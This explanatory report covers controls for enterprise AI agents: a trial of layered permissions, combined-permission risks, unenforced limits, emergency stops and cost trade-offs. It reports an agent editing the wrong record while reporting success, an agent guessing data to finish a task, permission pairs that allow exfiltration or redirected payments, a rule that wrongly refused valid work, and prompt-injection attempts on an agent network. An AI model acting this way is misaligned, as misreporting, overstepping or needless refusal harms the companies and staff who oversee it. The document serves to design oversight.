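A small trial in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) shows where one layer of control can make up for another. An agent did each of 25 tasks in a customer-management system twice, once with the paper's controls on and once with the main ones off. Most of the tasks were designed to provoke errors. The controls hid any action the user had no permission to take, checked for missing details, had the user choose when several records matched, and held sensitive jobs for a person's approval. The business application's own checks stayed on in both runs, including limits on which workspace (section of the system) a user could change.

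With the controls on, the agent completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With them off, it completed 17 and made two. The table shows what stopped or held its actions:

| Layer | Controls on | Controls off |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden actions | 3 | 0 |
| Check for missing details | 2 | 0 |
| Approval by a person | 6 | 0 |
| Application's workspace limits | 2 | 3 |
| Application's permission check | 0 | 3 |
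| Application's other business rules | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing (unsafe change made) | 0 | 2 |

The application's permission check fully compensated when actions were no longer hidden from the agent, but no other check caught the errors that followed when the agent stopped asking which record the user meant. When a user asked to update John's phone number and three clients had that name, the agent changed the wrong record and reported success. It also added a note to the wrong client. The user had permission to edit all of these records and the new data was in the right format, so every remaining check passed. The manufacturer has the same problem with Hartmann Seals and Hartmann Steel. Even with the controls on, the system asked for clarification in only three of four ambiguous cases, so asking isn't a complete remedy.

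The agent probably finished more work with the controls on because it received specific feedback about what was wrong. When asked to create a client called Acme, it learned that it needed an email address and a phone number, and asked the user for them. With the controls off, it received only a general failure message and guessed the values, succeeding on the third attempt. The paper counts this as a completed task, though it is unclear whether the final contact details were real.

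This is weak evidence for any particular layer. Sohail and Haider tested their own product with one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and ran each task only once per setting. Seeing no unsafe changes in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. They also switched the controls off together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They credit their layers with stopping every violation, but by their own count the application's workspace limits stopped two.

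### Harm from permitted abilities

A check on each action can miss the harm in a sequence of actions. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read customer records, because it has to match payments with orders, and to send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send the customer list to a supplier. An agent that can edit a supplier's bank details and schedule payments can likewise redirect money without exceeding either permission.

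Companies have long divided duties between employees so that nobody can both start and approve a payment, and Reid and colleagues suggest extending this practice to agents. The manufacturer's agent has six main abilities, from reading the mailbox to running scripts, which make 15 pairs. A manager could review these in an afternoon, asking what the agent could do with both abilities in each pair. A seventh ability would add six more pairs.

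When a combination of permissions is too useful to remove, the harness can make one permission depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, once the agent has opened a customer record, the harness could hold all email to outsiders for the rest of the session. This is a crude form of the label tracking that Costa and colleagues describe. It would block some harmless messages, but a small company could build it more easily than full label tracking.

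Giving the two abilities to separate agents helps only if the agents can't use each other's permissions. An agent tends to treat a request from another agent as already authorised. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking authority at every sensitive action and giving each agent in a chain narrower permissions than the one before.

### A time limit that nothing enforced

A control can also exist in the settings without having any effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this in their own software, which runs agents in repeated attempts until an independent check accepts the work. All 69 of their ready-made jobs had a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it, but checked elapsed time against it only between attempts. One job with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds in a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting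 stopped it.

An operator would have seen nothing wrong. The tests missed the fault too, because they used a demonstration program that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds. This also hid a second mistake, which was that 65 of the jobs allowed only 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, when a real agent typically needed 48 seconds for one. Enforcing those limits properly would have stopped most useful work.

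Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" For example, the manufacturer could write a test that places an order for $2,001 and passes only if the ordering system refuses it. It could then remove the $2,000 cap from a copy of the system and rerun the test, which should now fail because the order goes through. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the cap, and the manufacturer still doesn't know whether the cap works.

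The errors used in such tests need to change from time to time, because a clean result on familiar errors may mean only that the company has already fixed its checks to catch them. After Bhardwaj and colleagues had repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 171 pieces of work that the researchers had ruined by emptying files or replacing their contents with filler. When the researchers then ruined work in ways such as keeping a document's headings but leaving nothing underneath, the same checks accepted 14 of 60 pieces, or 23.3 per cent.

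### Caps on running costs

Besides the time limit, a job had caps on the number of attempts, the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers usually charge for), and the number of consecutive attempts that changed nothing. If that last cap were three, an agent facing a locked database would stop after three useless attempts, even if it was allowed ten in total.

Part of the time limit can be reserved for a handover note. In a 15-minute job, the agent might work for 14 minutes and spend the last one recording what it has done, so that the next run doesn't start from nothing. The final check of the work doesn't count towards the limit, and in the released software it can take as long as the job itself, so a job with a 15-minute limit can take up to 30 minutes.

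Costs are harder to predict when a later step can send work back to an earlier one. If *R* is the number of times this can happen in the whole job, and *m* is the maximum number of attempts at each step, the most attempts the job can use is

(1 + *R*) × the sum of *m* over all steps.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice, matches it with the order and drafts the payment. It gets up to four attempts at each step, so one pass through the three steps takes at most 12 attempts. It can also send work back to an earlier step twice, which allows at most three passes, or 36 attempts. If no attempt can cost more than 20 cents, processing the invoice will cost at most $7.20. The limit on sending work back needs to cover the whole job, because if each step had its own limit, two steps could send work back to each other forever.

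These caps protect the computing bill and make runaway agents stop, but they don't limit what the agent can buy.

### What the five pairs leave out

The five controls mostly limit what an agent may do. They don't identify which agent took an action or provide a way to stop an agent that is already running. Published catalogues are broader. Khoo and colleagues' ARC framework, from Singapore's GovTech, starts from an agent's capabilities, so it suits the pair-by-pair review described above. Reid and colleagues treat identity and logging as prerequisites for the other controls.

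Agent identity means each running copy of an agent has its own account, which the company links to a named employee. If two copies of the invoice agent use the clerk's login, the records will show only that the clerk made a payment, and a cap for each agent can't work. Logs should also record handovers between agents and how the receiving agent interpreted them. Otherwise, an investigator may find a wrong payment but not the misunderstanding behind it. Logs also need testing. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a mathematical proof that their log would reveal tampering, but for four releases the software didn't write the kind of log the proof described.

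Revoking a permission has to affect work already in progress. An early version of Sohail and Haider's system calculated permissions once, at the start of a session, so it missed later changes to a user's role.

An emergency stop must reach every agent involved. If the purchasing agent has asked three helper agents to collect quotations, stopping only the purchasing agent may leave the helpers running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal down the chain and giving each helper a limited lifespan in case the signal doesn't arrive. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the agent no time to write a handover note when a person uses the emergency stop, because that person wants it to stop immediately.

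### When the other agent belongs to another company

An emergency stop at the manufacturer can't cancel an order that a supplier has already started producing. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one company controls every agent, systems where several companies follow shared rules, and open settings with no shared rules. A company can move between these without noticing. For example, if a supplier starts using an agent to answer its sales email, the manufacturer's agent is negotiating with software that the manufacturer can't inspect.

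Each company then has only its own part of the record. The manufacturer can prove what its agent sent, but not how the supplier's agent interpreted it. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

Mistakes involving another company are also harder to reverse. The manufacturer can restore its own database, but it can't take back a confidential price once another company has seen it. As in the server purchase, its only recourse after an unwanted deal may be a dispute process. The two companies' agents may also run on the same commercial model and overlook the same error in a contract. Neither company will know that the agents share a model unless their agreement requires disclosure.

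Ideally, the companies would test their agents together before any real trade. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can test against an imitation of the supplier's agent, but the results will depend on how well the manufacturer guessed that agent's design.

Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any other agent in an open setting may be hostile. They cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that recorded 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. A separate investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts there without logging in, so a post could become dangerous after a company had checked it. The manufacturer's simplest protection is to let its agent answer strangers from a fixed price list and do nothing else.

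### What companies do now

Reid and colleagues also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and firms that supply agents. They found two common arrangements in mid-2026. Some agents help employees with work that a person can review or software can test, such as code and research. Others deal with the public but have strict limits and narrow jobs, such as extracting details from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook.

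Companies rarely connected agents across departments. When several agents shared a job, usually only one was active at a time, and it passed all its information to the next. Even most of the start-ups that Reid and colleagues knew of sold tightly limited agents.

By this standard, the manufacturer's agent is unusually ambitious, because it pays suppliers and places orders as well as reading documents. The consultations also suggest that many companies rely more on giving agents narrow jobs than on elaborate layers of control. However, the report gives no figures for how common each practice is, and it acknowledges only ten people for these consultations. Commercial forecasts are even weaker evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a projection by the research and advisory company Gartner that businesses will cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of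 rising costs and poor risk controls. The projection does not measure which controls work.

Strict approval before launch can also keep agents out of use. Reid and colleagues report that many never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list.

### Weighing the cost against the losses

In Sohail and Haider's trial, the controls increased the average time for a routine action from about 4.5 to 6 seconds, which hardly matters for invoices. A person had to step in on 8 of the 25 tasks, which could matter a great deal, although the tasks were designed to cause trouble and ordinary work should need less help.

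Suppose the manufacturer's controls hold 5 per cent of its 200 weekly invoices, and an employee who costs $50 an hour spends four minutes on each held invoice. Handling these 520 invoices a year costs about $1,700. If one in twenty of them misses a 2 per cent early-payment discount, and those invoices average $4,200, the company loses about another $2,200 a year. The total is about $3,900 a year. If the controls prevent one $18,000 loss every five years, they save an average of $3,600 a year, slightly less than they cost.

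The manufacturer could fix this by having someone decide on held payments the same day. Without the lost discounts, the controls would cost less than half of what they save. But if the controls held 32 per cent of invoices, the rate at which people had to step in during the trial, staff time alone would cost about $11,100 a year. An average can understate the value of a control that prevents a rare loss large enough to close the company.

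This calculation leaves out workarounds, which can cancel the benefit. Many Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts, and a clerk who faces constant refusals may start making payments outside the agent's system. Some refusals are mistakes. In Sohail and Haider's system, a badly written rule for updating clients rejected five valid attempts in a row before someone corrected it. The manufacturer should review refusals as well as losses, and fix any rule that mostly blocks legitimate work.

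The hardest number to find is how often an uncontrolled agent would cause a loss. Incident databases mostly contain failures that became public, and companies have little reason to publish the ones they catch. The manufacturer can keep its own record of blocked payments and note which ones an employee later confirmed were wrong.

### When to give an agent more authority

Reid and colleagues suggest that companies might assess a general-purpose agent more like an apprentice, gathering evidence over time instead of relying on one approval before launch. Unlike an apprentice, an agent can't be held responsible for its mistakes, so a named manager would have to accept the larger possible loss.

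A clean record is evidence that the agent is reliable only if the people checking it would have noticed errors. Suppose employees check 3,000 of the agent's payments and find nothing wrong, but they catch only half of the errors that the company plants as a test. The true error rate could still be about 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.5), or 0.2 per cent, which at 200 payments a week is about 21 wrong payments a year. The finance manager can compare the possible cost of those errors with the staff time she would save.

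A good record on small payments is also limited evidence about large ones, which are more attractive to fraudsters. Before the agent makes payments above $10,000 without approval, it should spend several months preparing them while the purchasing manager still decides whether to approve each one. The company can then compare the agent's recommendations with her decisions and investigate every difference, since either may have been wrong.

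The manufacturer should extend one permission at a time, after checking what the agent could do by combining the extended permission with its others. It should also confirm that the new limit is enforced and that staff can stop the agent and recover from a mistake. A newer version of the model can break rules more often than the one it replaces, so the agent's old record may no longer apply after an update. The manufacturer should then return the agent to its lower limit until it passes the tests again.
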